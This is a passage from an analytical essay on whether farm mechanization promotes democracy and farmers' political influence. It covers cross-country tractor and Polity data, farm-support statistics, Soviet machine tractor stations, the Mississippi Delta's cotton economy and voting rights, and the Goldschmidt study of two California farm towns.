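Finnish women won their council seats in a country that was already a democracy. Samuels and Thomson used tractor counts from most of the world to test whether farm machines help countries become democracies. They expected so, because landowners who no longer need cheap labor have less reason to oppose voting rights.

### Tractors and democracy scores

For *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?*, Samuels and Thomson collected tractor counts from 1930 to 2009, mostly from 1960 to 2000. They divided each count by the country's arable land, which excludes pasture and land under permanent crops such as coffee, where machines were slow to replace people. Their main measure of democracy was the Polity score, which rates how openly people compete for power, how a country chooses its leaders and what limits those leaders face. They used a scale from 0 to 100. They compared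 each year's score with the number of tractors five years earlier, to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect of democracy for a cause of it.

Samuels and Thomson gave each country a *fixed effect*, which means comparing it only with itself over time. Comparing rich countries with poor ones would prove little, because they differ in too many ways. Norway has more tractors per hectare than Ethiopia and is more democratic, but the two also differ in wealth, climate and history. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one country averages 2 tractors per 1,000 hectares and a democracy score of 20, while another averages 40 tractors and a score of 90. The result depends on whether the first country scores above 20 after years with more than 2 tractors, and whether the second scores above 90 after years with more than 40, not on the gap between the two countries. This removes the influence of anything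 that stays the same in a country, such as its terrain or colonial past, but not the influence of things that change at the same time as tractor numbers.

Compared this way, a tenfold rise in tractors per hectare goes with a rise of about 16 points out of 100 in the Polity score, and a doubling goes with roughly 5 points. The tenfold rise is about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) in the logarithm of tractors per hectare, which Samuels and Thomson used. The appendix to *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* puts that standard deviation at 2.29. The 16 points are 0.44 standard deviations of the Polity score.

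They also tried two scores from the Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem. One emphasizes free elections, and the other adds individual rights and limits on the state. The table shows how many standard deviations each score rises for a one-standard-deviation rise in tractors.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Polity | V-Dem, elections | V-Dem, elections and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
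| Country, income and democracy in the region | about 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| All of these, and the year | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Adjusting for income per person and for how many neighboring countries were democratic reduces the Polity result by about 40 percent, mostly because of the adjustment for neighbors. The last row adds *year effects*, which remove whatever happened to all countries in the same year. Many countries became democratic in the 1980s and early 1990s, after decades in which tractors had spread across much of the world. Without year effects, a country that became democratic in that period could look like evidence that tractors bring democracy. Adding them means that a country supports the theory only if its tractors and its score both rose more than was usual at the time.

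The Polity result falls to half its original size, or about 2.5 points for each doubling of tractors. Neither V-Dem result is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so both could easily be due to chance. Even before year effects were included, adding tractors to a model with income and regional democracy raised the share of within-country change it explained only from 32 to 33 percent. Samuels and Thomson call tractors a "small" variable and did not expect them to explain most transitions. A country's tractor sales would be little help in predicting when it would become democratic.

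### What else could explain the link

Economic growth is the obvious alternative explanation. When factories draw workers off the land, farm wages rise and tractors become worth buying. Factories also create unions and a middle class that may press for the vote. Tractors per hectare and income per person have a correlation of 0.77 in the data, where 1 would be a perfect match, so their effects are hard to separate. Adjusting for income helps, but two countries with the same income can still differ a lot in how many people live in cities or went to school. Samuels and Thomson also tried adjusting for oil income, income inequality and openness to foreign capital, and the main result held. They deliberately kept the list short because mechanization may itself have changed some of the factors they could adjust for, and adjusting for those would hide part of its effect.

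Democracy could also lead farmers to buy more tractors. The five-year lag only partly rules this out, because political systems tend to last. Suppose a country becomes democratic in 1975 and its new government helps farmers buy machines. It will have many tractors in 1985 and will probably still be a democracy in 1990, so tractors will appear to come first in the lagged data.

Economists often deal with this kind of problem by finding an *instrument*, something that affects the number of machines but could affect politics only through them. Caprettini and Voth used clay soil for this purpose in England. Samuels and Thomson rejected this approach for two reasons. First, soil, terrain and climate hardly change, so they can't easily explain why a country had few tractors in one decade and many in the next. Second, across countries they also affect economic growth and civil war, either of which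 can change a government. The second problem was smaller for Caprettini and Voth because all their parishes were under the same Parliament.

Another of the study's results bears on whether landowners' need for labor explains the link between tractors and democracy. In the 70 countries with data on the share of families who work in farming but own no land, adjusting for that share reduces the estimated link only from 0.44 to 0.40. If tractors promoted democracy by ending landowners' dependence on these families, we would expect a larger drop. Samuels and Thomson interpret the drop as support for their argument. It may be small partly because the measure counts landless families rather than how much landowners need their labor.

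The other result fits their theory better. Growth in tractors had almost no correlation (−0.07) with changes in a country's land inequality, so the link between tractors and democracy probably doesn't come from big estates breaking up. But when Samuels and Thomson adjusted for the share of land-owning family farms, the tractor result fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level, while the spread of family farms predicted democracy about as well as tractors did.

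All of these scores describe national governments. The Polity score covers competition for power and limits on leaders, so a country could improve on it without its farmworkers gaining any say. V-Dem's electoral score does account for who can vote, but it is one of the scores for which the link becomes weak once year effects are included. Samuels and Thomson expect machines to weaken farmworkers politically, and their limited evidence concerns what landowners will tolerate.

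### Many farmers taxed, few farmers subsidized

Farm policy bears more directly on political influence, because it shows who gains and who pays. Krueger was puzzled that governments tend to tax farmers where farmers are the majority and subsidize them where they are few. Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen (2013) examined this pattern in *Political Economy of Public Policies*, using a World Bank database covering 82 countries between 1955 and 2010.

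Much of the taxation is indirect. A government may tax crop exports, but it can also put tariffs on imported manufactures, so that farmers pay more for what they buy and factories can outbid them for workers. Anderson and colleagues therefore use a *relative rate of assistance*. If policy changes farmers' returns by *A* percent and those of other producers of traded goods by *N* percent, the relative rate is

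100 × [(100 + *A*) / (100 + *N*) − 1].

If an export tax lowers farmers' returns by 20 percent and tariffs raise manufacturers' returns by 25 percent, the relative rate is 100 × (80/125 − 1), or −36 percent. The bias against farmers is then nearly twice what the export tax alone would cause.

The change was dramatic in parts of Asia, as these average relative rates show.

| Economy | 1960s | 1980s | 2000s |
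|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | −13% | 126% | 148% |
| Taiwan | −4% | 20% | 63% |
| China | no estimate | −54% | 2% |
| India | −51% | −11% | 0% |
| Pakistan | −63% | −37% | −13% |
| Sri Lanka | −67% | −45% | −16% |

Income and farmland per person together account for 59 percent of the variation in relative rates worldwide. They account for 72 percent in Asia but only 7 percent in Africa. Anderson and colleagues cite research by Robert Bates and Steven Block on African leaders' home regions. In Kenya and Ivory Coast, leaders from areas that grew coffee and cocoa taxed those crops lightly. In Tanzania and Ghana, leaders who relied on cities and dry regions took much of the export revenue.

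Some rich countries are exceptions too. Policy in Australia and New Zealand was biased against farmers for most of the twentieth century because tariffs protected manufacturing more than farming. Both governments have since removed nearly all support from the two sectors. Argentina had joined the general move away from export taxes but brought them back in 2002.

Much of the pattern depends on how many people share the cost of helping farmers. In a country of 100 households, 60 of which farm, giving each farm household $100 costs each of the other 40 households $150. If only five households farm, the same gift costs each of the other 95 about $5. Higher food prices also hurt poor families more, and factory owners fear that these prices will lead workers to ask for higher pay. As the farm population shrinks, farmers have fewer votes but also face less opposition. Anderson and colleagues cite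 two theoretical studies in which, under plausible assumptions, the drop in opposition matters more.

On this account, farmers need not have become more powerful, because everyone else had less reason to object. Another explanation, that farmers became better organized, does involve power. Better roads and communications make it easier for farmers to act together, and food processors and other agribusinesses often lobby on the same side. Olson's point about small groups explains less, because, as Anderson and colleagues note, farmers in rich countries are still very numerous and don't all want the same things.

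Decline may itself encourage lobbying. In a growing industry, a subsidy attracts newcomers, who soon compete away the gain. Few people enter a shrinking industry, so those who remain can keep what they win. Farm incomes also tend to lag behind when the rest of the economy grows, so farmers feel aggrieved and politicians can win their support by offering help.

Voting rights also affected farm policy. Alessandro Olper, Jan Falkowski and Johan Swinnen, whose research Anderson and colleagues describe, found that countries taxed farmers less or subsidized them more after becoming democracies. A return to dictatorship did not measurably reverse this. Other historical work found that giving the vote to small farmers and tenants in the early twentieth century led to more protection for farming, while reforms that enfranchised both supporters and opponents of protection had no such effect. These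 findings are also a reason to doubt the order of events in the tractor study, since farmers who get better prices from a new democracy can afford more tractors.

But voting rights can't be the only cause of the shift from taxing to subsidizing farmers, because it also happened in countries without free elections. Stalin and Mao taxed farmers heavily when their countries were poor. The Soviet Union subsidized farmers under Brezhnev, when it was richer, and so did most of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in the 1970s and 1980s.

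None of this shows that farmworkers gained influence. Hired pickers have no crop to sell at the higher price, and they pay more for food if the government raises food prices too. They may keep their jobs a little longer if higher prices lead growers to plant more, but growers may also use the money to buy machines that replace them.

### Farm support today

The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes the best current figures. Its *producer support estimate* combines government payments to farmers with the effect of policies that push farm prices above or below world prices, and gives the total as a share of farmers' gross receipts. Most of the 2023–25 averages below come from *Las ayudas a la agricultura subieron casi un 15% en dos años* (Ruíz Simón, 2026), and the British figure comes from *UK farmers receive less support than EU counterparts, OECD finds* (FarmingUK,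 2026).

| Country or group | Net support as a share of gross farm receipts |
|---|---|
| Iceland | 52% |
| South Korea, Norway, Switzerland | over 40% |
| Japan | over 35% |
| European Union | 17.4% |
| China | 13.5% |
| United Kingdom | 13% |
| OECD average | just under 13% |
| United States | 8% |
| India | −9.2% |

The Indian figure is from Makhana Mornings' *OECD's India farm-support estimate looks beyond subsidy spending* (2026). India's government supports its farmers with payments worth 10.7 percent of their receipts, but the net figure is negative because its price policies, which benefit people who buy food, cost farmers about 20 percent. In 2022–24 India accounted for 83 percent of the $179 billion a year that such policies cost farmers across 54 countries, according to the OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025).

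India and the richest countries still fit the old pattern, but the average gap between rich and poorer countries has shrunk. Support in OECD countries fell from 28 percent of farm receipts in 2000–02 to 13 percent in 2022–24, while in the emerging economies that the OECD tracks it rose from 3.8 to 6.7 percent. China's share of all positive support to producers rose from 7 to 44 percent. The number of farmers in rich countries did not grow over those two decades, so having few farmers doesn't guarantee that support will hold steady.

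Total support has recently risen again. According to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026), it exceeded $950 billion across 56 countries in 2025, nearly 15 percent above 2023, and grew faster than farm production. In OECD countries, most of the increase came from direct payments to farmers, including disaster aid.

These figures are a rough guide to political influence. World prices and exchange rates can change a country's estimate even when its policies stay the same. Some of the support also goes to people other than farmers. The OECD estimates that only about 25 percent of the value of subsidies for inputs such as fuel, seed and fertilizer ends up as extra income for farmers, partly because the companies that sell these inputs capture some of the benefit.

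### Soviet tractors under state ownership

In the 1930s the Soviet Union acquired hundreds of thousands of tractors while its government became more repressive. Samuels and Thomson's average result would suggest the opposite, but few of their observations come from that decade. Their argument also concerns private landowners, whom the Soviet state had replaced.

From 1929 the Soviet government forced peasants to pool their land and animals in collective farms. Merl, in *Soviet Collectivization under Stalin, 1925 to 1953*, describes this as subjugating the peasantry to transfer capital from farming to industry. Peasants could still withhold their effort and their animals. By the end of 1932, according to *The Politotdel* (2017), they had decimated the herds of cattle and draft animals through neglect or outright sabotage, and a famine was growing. The loss of draft animals hurt the villages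 as well as the state, because peasants needed them for plowing.

The Soviet state owned the tractors that replaced the horses and kept them in **machine tractor stations**, depots that did the plowing and much of the other heavy work for nearby collective farms. *Political Role of Machine-Tractor Stations*, an extract from Mervyn Matthews's 1974 collection of Soviet documents, dates the national system to June 1929. By 1934 the stations had also taken over most of the collective farms' machinery, and by 1940 they served more than 90 percent of the farms' plowland. A Soviet article, *Experience of Machine-Tractor Stations Under Wartime Conditions*, counts 6,980 stations just before the war.

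An American farmer who fell out with a tractor dealer could go to another one, or get by with horses for a season. A collective farm that had lost its horses depended on the station's tractors. If they didn't come in spring, the farm had little means of planting a full crop, and members who wanted to resist the state's demands for grain had to consider that risk.

The stations also gave the Communist Party a base in the countryside, where it had few local organizations. In January 1933 the party's leadership passed a resolution ordering the stations to set up political departments. Under the resolution, a primary task of these departments was to ensure that collective farms delivered what they owed the state, on time and without conditions. They were to monitor how the farms assigned jobs, including "who is working the sowing or harvesting machine" and who counted the grain. They were also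 to expel people they considered anti-Soviet, combat theft and absence from work, and publicize the courts' punishments. An official who came with the tractors could see how much grain a farm had harvested, which made it harder for the farm to hide any.

A resolution is evidence of what party leaders wanted, not of what happened in each village. In this one, they complained that theft was flourishing inside the stations and that hostile people had got jobs there, so the party's control was far from complete when the departments began. But under their plan, whoever owned the machines could decide which farms got their fields plowed and could put people in place to watch the harvest.

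Moore's theory suggests one reason why machines did not end the coercion, which is that they hadn't replaced enough people. Even by the Soviet article's boastful account, combines harvested slightly less than half of the collective farms' land under the main grain crops before the war. The state still needed peasants to harvest the rest, which is presumably why the resolution listed failure to turn up for work among the things to fight. The state also wanted the grain itself, and a government that takes the harvest has a reason to control farmers however few it needs, unlike a landlord who only wants cheap labor.

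Khrushchev's government later abolished the stations, but Merl argues in *Why the Soviet Union under Khrushchev and Brezhnev failed* that farms still didn't get the good equipment they needed to save labor, particularly for raising livestock. Soviet farming therefore still depended on a lot of manual labor in the years when the state went from taxing farmers to subsidizing them.

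## Case history: sharecroppers and planters in the cotton South

Black farmworkers in the cotton South lost most of their leverage over planters between the 1940s and the 1960s. In the 1960s they also regained the vote that southern states had taken from their grandparents. Samuels and Thomson's argument would connect the two changes, since planters with machines had less reason to fear workers who could vote. Events in the Mississippi Delta, the flat cotton country in the state's northwest, partly support this idea but also raise serious problems for it.

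### How planters held their workers

Planters used favors as well as force. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) treats paternalism as an unwritten contract. A planter recouped what he spent on credit, medical care or help with the law because loyal workers needed less supervision and moved away less often.

In an earlier article, *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (1985), Alston and Ferrie argued that discrimination by the state made a planter's protection more valuable. A family that could expect a fair hearing in court would not have needed a planter to speak for it. Planters therefore had a reason to keep the courts unfair, and they helped do so.

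Landowners also profited from keeping their workers away from the polls. Naidu, in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, found that the new voting laws raised the value of an acre of farmland by 3.5 percent, even though the Black population fell by 4 percent. Naidu calculated that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 percent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 percent.

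Violence reinforced the laws. *A Poll Tax by any Other Name* (Jones, Troesken and Walsh, 2012) found that legal restrictions and informal methods such as lynching both reduced Black voting, and that each made the other more effective. *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe* (Jerome, 2020), a history of how Delta planters mechanized, reports that 247 of Mississippi's 654 recorded lynchings between 1877 and 1950 took place in the Delta's eighteen counties.

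If planters kept up this system because they needed pickers, it should have weakened wherever cotton growing did. The boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton bolls, provides a test. It crossed from Mexico into Texas in 1892 and had reached most of the cotton South by the early 1920s. In *When Coercive Economies Fail*, Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith (2020) compared how counties changed after the weevil arrived, according to how much cotton each had grown in 1890. Lynchings fell by about 0.04 a year in the average county, roughly equal to the average annual number per county. The drop became clear only after about five years. By the late 1950s, Black voter registration was also higher in counties where the weevil had arrived earlier, by about half a percentage point per extra year where cotton had been moderately important.

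Feigenbaum and colleagues conclude that repression eased because Black workers were leaving for the North. Those workers still had some leverage because planters wanted them to stay, so they were in a better position than pickers replaced by machines. The voting result is less certain than the lynching result because it compares counties at a single date. Not every kind of coercion declined. Another study found that Georgia counties locked up more Black people after the weevil came, and southern support for civil rights in Congress weakened.

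### Crop payments and a tenants' union

Large planters had strong influence over the New Deal program that paid landowners to grow less cotton. Oscar Johnston, who managed the biggest plantation in the Delta, held a senior post in the agency that ran it. Mordecai Ezekiel, one of President Roosevelt's farm advisers, wrote that owners were receiving "the lion's share of the benefits", notably in cotton. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal pointed out in *An American Dilemma* (1944) that the payments also gave planters cash to spend on machines.

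Whatley and Alston disagreed about how the payments hurt tenants, but planters evicted enough of them to provoke a response. Southern Exposure (1974) puts the number of evicted tenants and sharecroppers in the thousands. In mid-1934, eleven white and seven Black men founded what became the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union at a schoolhouse in the Arkansas Delta.

Organizing was dangerous. In 1919, armed white men had killed more than a hundred people after Black sharecroppers met in a church near Elaine, Arkansas, to seek better pay. Members of the new union faced beatings, kidnappings and jail. They still struck in 1935, and several landowners agreed to pay more, according to the Jackson Free Press. By 1937 the union claimed tens of thousands of members in five states.

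Tenants were much less able to keep federal help. The Farm Security Administration, a federal agency set up in 1937, lent money to struggling tenants, organized cooperatives and pressed for fairer contracts. Planters and their representatives in Congress fought the agency and in 1943 slashed the programs that threatened them most, according to the historian J. Morgan Kousser's Independent Institute review of Alston and Ferrie's later book. Few of the southern tenants hurt by the cuts could vote.

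### Why Congress left farmworkers out

Congress also excluded farmworkers from the main social and labor laws of the New Deal. The Social Security Act of 1935 gave them neither old-age insurance nor unemployment insurance. The National Labor Relations Act of the same year protected the right to form a union, but it did not cover farmworkers. Neither did the federal minimum wage of 1938. A planter could therefore fire a man for joining the tenants' union without breaking federal labor law.

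Alston and Ferrie blame southern planters for the gap in social insurance. A worker who expected a government pension would have depended less on the planter and might have been less loyal. Southern Democrats could act on the planters' concern because they rarely lost elections and Congress gave committee chairs to its longest-serving members.

The best evidence for this view is how far the law departed from expert advice. The staff of the committee that drafted the bill made recommendations very different from the final act, and the government kept their reports confidential for decades, apparently for that reason. A former assistant to Edwin Witte, who directed the work, told Alston and Ferrie in a 1983 interview that Witte was willing to give in to southern pressure to save the rest of the bill.

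The rival explanation for excluding farmworkers is administrative. Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, warned Congress about the practical problems of including agriculture. Farm and domestic workers had little contact with the tax system, which would have to collect their contributions. Alston and Ferrie answer that employers could have put stamps in a worker's book, as Britain arranged when it began to bring farm laborers into its system in 1936. The British example supports their argument by showing that the problem could be solved, but it also supports the administrative explanation, because Britain had no sharecroppers and had still left its farmworkers out until then.

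Alston and Ferrie did not rule out racism, which many people assume was the motive for excluding farmworkers, but they considered the evidence too ambiguous to make it the main cause. They point out that southern legislators made no special exception for poor whites, although some states had made one when they restricted the vote. Kousser notes that the exclusion affected more white people than Black people. Congress recorded no votes on these exclusions, so voting records can't settle the question.

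The welfare programs that states ran themselves are more revealing. Southern states that paid aid to poor mothers in 1934 gave an average of $19.68 per recipient, compared with $25.82 elsewhere. Later, Louisiana and Georgia were among the first states to refuse help to mothers of children aged seven and over if officials presumed the mothers could find field work. The rule's only apparent purpose was to supply field hands. Planters' wish for cheap labor was probably a major reason for the federal exclusions too, but paternalism may not have been essential. Kousser observes that California's big growers offered their migrant workers little protection and fought government interference just as hard.

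### The Delta Council looks for a machine

The Second World War gave Delta workers better terms than any law had. Coahoma County lost 8 percent of its people between 1940 and 1943, many of them to war work or the army. The pay for picking a hundred pounds of cotton rose from $1.00 to about $2.50 in 1943, and to as much as $3.25 in 1944. Some sharecroppers neglected their own crops to pick for wages.

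Planters tried to hold wages down by agreeing on a maximum wage and by using prisoners of war and Mexican workers. In 1943 a group of them asked local Black leaders why people were leaving. The leaders named violence, loan sharks and poor schools, among other reasons. The white men were at first "ready to walk out", according to Jerome, but the two groups went on to discuss better schools.

The planters' lasting response was to mechanize. Leading planters and businessmen had formed the Delta Council in 1938, and it had 3,000 members ten years later. Jerome shows that the Council worked hard for mechanization, though many histories describe it as something that federal policy or new inventions brought to a reluctant South. The Council helped direct and pay for research at the state's experiment station in Stoneville, which in 1944 joined International Harvester in raising a crop entirely by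 machine on 80 acres near Clarksdale. The Council also had allies in the legislature, including Walter Sillers, a former Council president who was speaker of the Mississippi House from 1944 to 1966.

In 1947 Johnston assured readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that machines on his plantation would only replace people who had already gone. Before the war 850 families had lived there, and 300 of their houses were now empty. He added that this depended on the government not cutting cotton acreage, but the government later cut it. The company stopped using tenant labor after the 1957 season, and its remaining tenants had no way to hold it to Johnston's assurance.

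Mexican guestworkers gave planters another alternative to local labor. Growers in the Mississippi and Arkansas Deltas brought in more than 300,000 of them between 1948 and 1964, according to the conference paper *Somos Amantes Del Trabajo*.

The Council expected machines to destroy jobs, so it tried to attract factories to provide new ones. Jerome's figures for the Delta show how far it succeeded.

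| Year | All jobs | Manufacturing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 266,763 | 8,487 |
| 1960 | 165,219 | 15,666 |
| 1970 | 143,300 | 27,651 |

Factories added about 19,000 jobs, but total employment fell by 123,000. The Council also supported tractor schools and a vocational college for Black students, all within segregation. Its members wanted workers to learn new skills without changing their place in society.

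The tenants' union, which had renamed itself the National Farm Labor Union, also changed its approach. In 1947 its president, H. L. Mitchell, called on the federal government to move displaced workers into industrial jobs. In the Delta the union largely stopped confronting planters and instead found its members temporary work in the Northeast. This made sense for people who could no longer win much by staying, but it did not restore their leverage at home.

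### Did the machine end southern resistance to welfare?

According to Alston and Ferrie, planters had nothing more to gain from paternalism once machines picked the cotton, and they were happy for taxpayers to support the poor instead. Southern committee chairmen then stopped blocking welfare bills, which made Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programs possible. In an extreme case, the owners of the Wilson plantation in Arkansas told Alston and Ferrie that its workforce fell from 10,000 to 100 in the early 1960s, with almost all of the drop in a single year.

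Events in Congress partly support this. In 1964 southern-dominated committees approved both the Food Stamp Act and the Economic Opportunity Act, the main law in Johnson's War on Poverty (Ballantyne 2023, *Moderate Southern Senators, Hunger, and Welfare in the Long 1960s*). Planters had another reason to accept the War on Poverty. Most of its benefits went to northern cities, so it encouraged Black families to move there just as they threatened to win power in plantation counties.

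The timing is a problem, however. Congress brought farmworkers into Social Security in steps, in 1950, 1954 and 1956. Kousser asks why southern politicians stopped protecting paternalism then, before most growers had picking machines. Machines picked just under 7 percent of the Delta's cotton in 1949 and 45 percent in 1956, so Kousser's objection is strongest for the 1950 step.

Alston and Ferrie's 1993 article dates the mechanization of the harvest to the 1950s, which narrows the gap a little. They could also reply that planters expected the machine. Johnston was praising it in 1947, and a sociologist who studied Coahoma County in the 1940s found a "machine psychology" even among planters who had bought little machinery. But if planters could change their politics at any time between the first demonstration and the last hand-picked crop, almost no date would count against the theory. Alston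 and Ferrie also can't say that old-age insurance hardly mattered to planters, because their explanation of the 1935 exclusions assumes that it mattered.

The 1969 Senate vote on a much more generous food stamp bill also fits poorly with the idea that machines changed planters' minds. If they had, many of the bill's southern supporters should have come from the old plantation states. Eight of the 24 southern senators, counting Kentucky's, voted for the bill. Arkansas and Texas, which grew a lot of cotton, supplied one each, but only Ernest Hollings of South Carolina came from the Deep South.

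Southern politicians were also answering to different voters by then. Kousser mentions that cities and suburbs had grown and that nearly 40 percent of Black southern adults had registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act. The economist William Collins, reviewing Alston and Ferrie's 1999 book *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, praised its logic but noted that paternalism is hard to measure, so strong statistical evidence is hard to find. Mechanization probably made southern congressmen less determined to block federal spending, but as Kousser says, historians would need direct evidence from the congressmen's own words or papers to show that it was the main cause.

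### Evictions and the strike of 1965

A planter who evicted a family for political reasons in 1943 lost workers he needed at picking time, but by the early 1960s he might no longer need them. In August 1962 Fannie Lou Hamer, who had worked on a plantation near Ruleville for eighteen years, tried to register to vote. The owner told her to withdraw her application or leave, and she left.

The historian Greta de Jong's *The Man Don't Need Me Anymore* describes the hardship that such reprisals and mechanization together caused. She argues that southern officials designed welfare and development policies to encourage Black people to leave. Their departure spared wealthy white families any responsibility for workers they no longer needed and reduced the number of potential Black voters.

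Some of those who stayed tried to strike. Cotton workers in Shaw, Mississippi, began organizing early in 1965, and by April their Mississippi Freedom Labor Union had about a thousand members in six counties. At its peak it had 1,350 members, with about 350 on strike, according to the SNCC Digital Gateway, a history site about the civil rights group SNCC. *Revolt in the Delta* (Rapp, 1965) reported that July that the strikers wanted $1.25 an hour and an eight-hour day instead of $3.50 a day. That would have raised a day's pay to $10. The hourly rate they wanted was the federal minimum wage at the time for workers the law covered.

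Many of the strikers were choppers, who weeded between the cotton plants, and weedkillers were starting to replace them. Planters evicted union families, some of whom lived for months in tents near Tribbett. Seventy people occupied a barracks at the Greenville Air Force base to press for federal aid, as the Civil Rights Movement Archive's *Mississippi Freedom Labor Union* records. Some strikers began building their own settlement, Strike City. The federal poverty program promised to help but backed out under pressure from Mississippi's senators, according to the Roz Payne Sixties Archive's *Strike City*. Workers in Tennessee formed a similar union that July and elected as chairman a tractor driver, who lost his job the same day.

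The tenants' union had won raises from several landowners in 1935, before planters could buy picking machines. The comparison is rough because that union was far larger than the later one. But machines also help to explain the difference in size, since they had already displaced many of the people who might have joined the later union.

After 1965, members of the Freedom Labor Union turned to government and tried to gain a say in how local officials ran the War on Poverty, according to the chapter *The Freedom Labor Union*. Farmworkers made one important legal gain in these years when Congress voted in 1966 to extend the minimum wage to larger farms, starting at $1.00 an hour in 1967. But the minimum wage also gave planters another reason to replace choppers with chemicals.

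### What won back the vote

A Supreme Court ruling brought the first large increase in Black voter registration in the South. Only about 3 percent of Black adults there were registered to vote in 1940. In 1944 the Court struck down the white primary, which had kept Black voters out of the Democratic contests that decided most southern elections. Registration rose to 12 percent by 1947 and 20 percent by 1952 (Wright 2020, *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South*). Most of these voters lived in cities, so the ruling did little for people on plantations.

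Registration then grew slowly and almost stopped, rising from 29.1 percent in 1960 to 29.4 percent in 1962, although machines were by then picking about half of the country's cotton. In 1962 five civil rights organizations started the Voter Education Project, which registered about 700,000 people in two and a half years but made very little progress in Alabama, Louisiana or Mississippi. When volunteers helped some 17,000 Black Mississippians apply to register in the summer of 1964, officials accepted fewer than 10 percent of them. Black people made up nearly half of Mississippi's population but only 5 percent of its registered voters, according to ANCHOR, a North Carolina history site.

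Mississippi Delta planters were among the keenest promoters of the cotton picker, and machines were harvesting almost half of their crop by 1956. Yet in 1964 Mississippi was still rejecting nearly every Black applicant for voter registration. This counts against the idea that machines made planters more willing to accept democracy.

The Voting Rights Act of August 1965 ended this quickly. In the areas it covered, which included all of Mississippi, it banned literacy tests and let the attorney general send federal examiners to enroll voters. By the end of 1967 examiners had registered more than 150,000 Black southerners, and local registrars, who knew that examiners could replace them, had registered more than twice as many. In Mississippi the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 percent before the Act to about 60 percent in 1967.

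Mickey (2015), in *Paths Out of Dixie*, treats the southern states as authoritarian governments inside a democratic country. They were undemocratic even for white people, many of whom could not vote, and there was only one party to choose. According to Scalawag's summary, *Robert Mickey, Paths Out of Dixie* (2015), he argues that these governments gave way under pressure from Black activists, the federal government and the national Democratic Party. Planters who needed less labor may have resisted less fiercely, but those in the Delta gave little sign of supporting democracy.

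Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, gives machines a larger role, arguing that the cotton picker helped make the civil rights movement possible. The picker did weaken the planters' economic reason for segregation. But Black people in the Delta were already organizing while most of the crop was still picked by hand. In May 1952, between 5,000 and 10,000 people came to Mound Bayou for the first annual meeting of the Regional Council of Negro Leadership. Its founder, the physician T. R. M. Howard, had modeled it on the Delta Council, which refused to endorse it.

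The main speaker at Mound Bayou was William Dawson, a Black congressman from Chicago, who urged the crowd to register to vote. Many of Chicago's voters had come from the South, where most of them could not have voted. Migrants like them gave northern Democrats a reason to defy the party's southern wing. Mechanization probably also contributed by helping to move people to places where they could vote, although wartime jobs had drawn many of them north before the mechanical picker was on sale.

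Of these causes, the movement and federal enforcement have the strongest evidence behind them. Registration in Mississippi barely changed for years as machines spread, then jumped when the Act took effect. The Johnson administration was already preparing a tougher law when police attacked marchers at Selma, Alabama, in March 1965, largely because registration drives had shown how firmly some states would resist. Northern voters probably made Congress more willing to pass the law, but their effect is harder to measure. The falling demand for labor seems to have had the least direct effect. It may have made some planters care less about the outcome, but it also made it easier for them to evict people who tried to register.

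### What the vote could and could not win

The vote brought practical gains fairly soon. Wright describes surveys that found more paved roads and streetlights in Black neighborhoods, and more Black people in public jobs, including the police. State governments also sent more money to counties with large Black populations where the Act had ended literacy tests. The number of Black officials in the states the Act covered rose from 72 in 1965 to nearly a thousand in 1974.

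White politicians limited these gains by replacing district elections with countywide ones, merging counties to create white majorities, and abolishing offices that Black candidates sought. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (1968) devoted more than half of its report to such methods. More white people were also registering. The Harvard Crimson reported that in Mississippi's 1967 Democratic primary, Black voters would have made up less than 30 percent of the expected turnout even if all of them had voted. All seven candidates called themselves segregationists.

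For a family without work, food stamps probably mattered more than who held office, but votes could help families get them. Hollings quietly sought the support of Black ministers in 1968, when their congregations' votes were becoming important to his reelection. After winning, he toured poor districts and secured a trial of free stamps in two South Carolina counties.

Elsewhere people had to buy their stamps every month, which was often impossible for a family that had lost its plantation income. Counties decided whether to offer stamps, and fewer people got help when a county switched from free surplus food to stamps. Ballantyne adds that the moderate senators who fought hunger also opposed a guaranteed income and supported making aid depend on low-paid work.

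Black southerners also regained the vote after many of them had left the South. The Delta's population fell from 607,741 in 1950 to 498,010 in 1970, and in those years Mississippi lost two of its seven seats in the US House of Representatives. Incomes in the Delta rose from 39 percent of the national median in 1960 to 69 percent in 1980, probably in part because many of the poorest people had moved away. Voters in Holmes County, on the Delta's eastern edge, elected a Black candidate, Robert Clark, to the state legislature in 1967, but fifty years later Holmes was the second-poorest county in the United States.

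## Case history: farm towns, unions and the tomato harvester in California

In 1944 Arvin, a farm town in California's Central Valley, had no town government, so county officials made decisions that residents of Dinuba, in the same valley, made through local elections. Large farms surrounded Arvin, and smaller family farms surrounded Dinuba. Walter Goldschmidt, an anthropologist then working for the USDA, compared the two to find out whether large farms harmed the towns that depended on them.

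### Two farm towns

In *As You Sow* (1978), a new edition of his 1940s research, Goldschmidt says he chose this pair because both towns grew irrigated, high-value crops worth about $2.5 million a year, in the same climate and at similar distances from cities. Interviewers visited a tenth of the households in and around each town and recorded people's work and living conditions and which clubs, churches and social events they took part in. Goldschmidt also interviewed local leaders and took retail sales from state tax records.

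| | Dinuba (small farms) | Arvin (large farms) |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 62 | 35 |
| Retail sales in a year | $4.4 million | $2.5 million |
| Breadwinners working for farm wages | under a third | nearly two thirds |
| Schools | four elementary, one high school | one elementary |
| Parks | three | none, but a company lent a playground |
| Newspapers | two | one |

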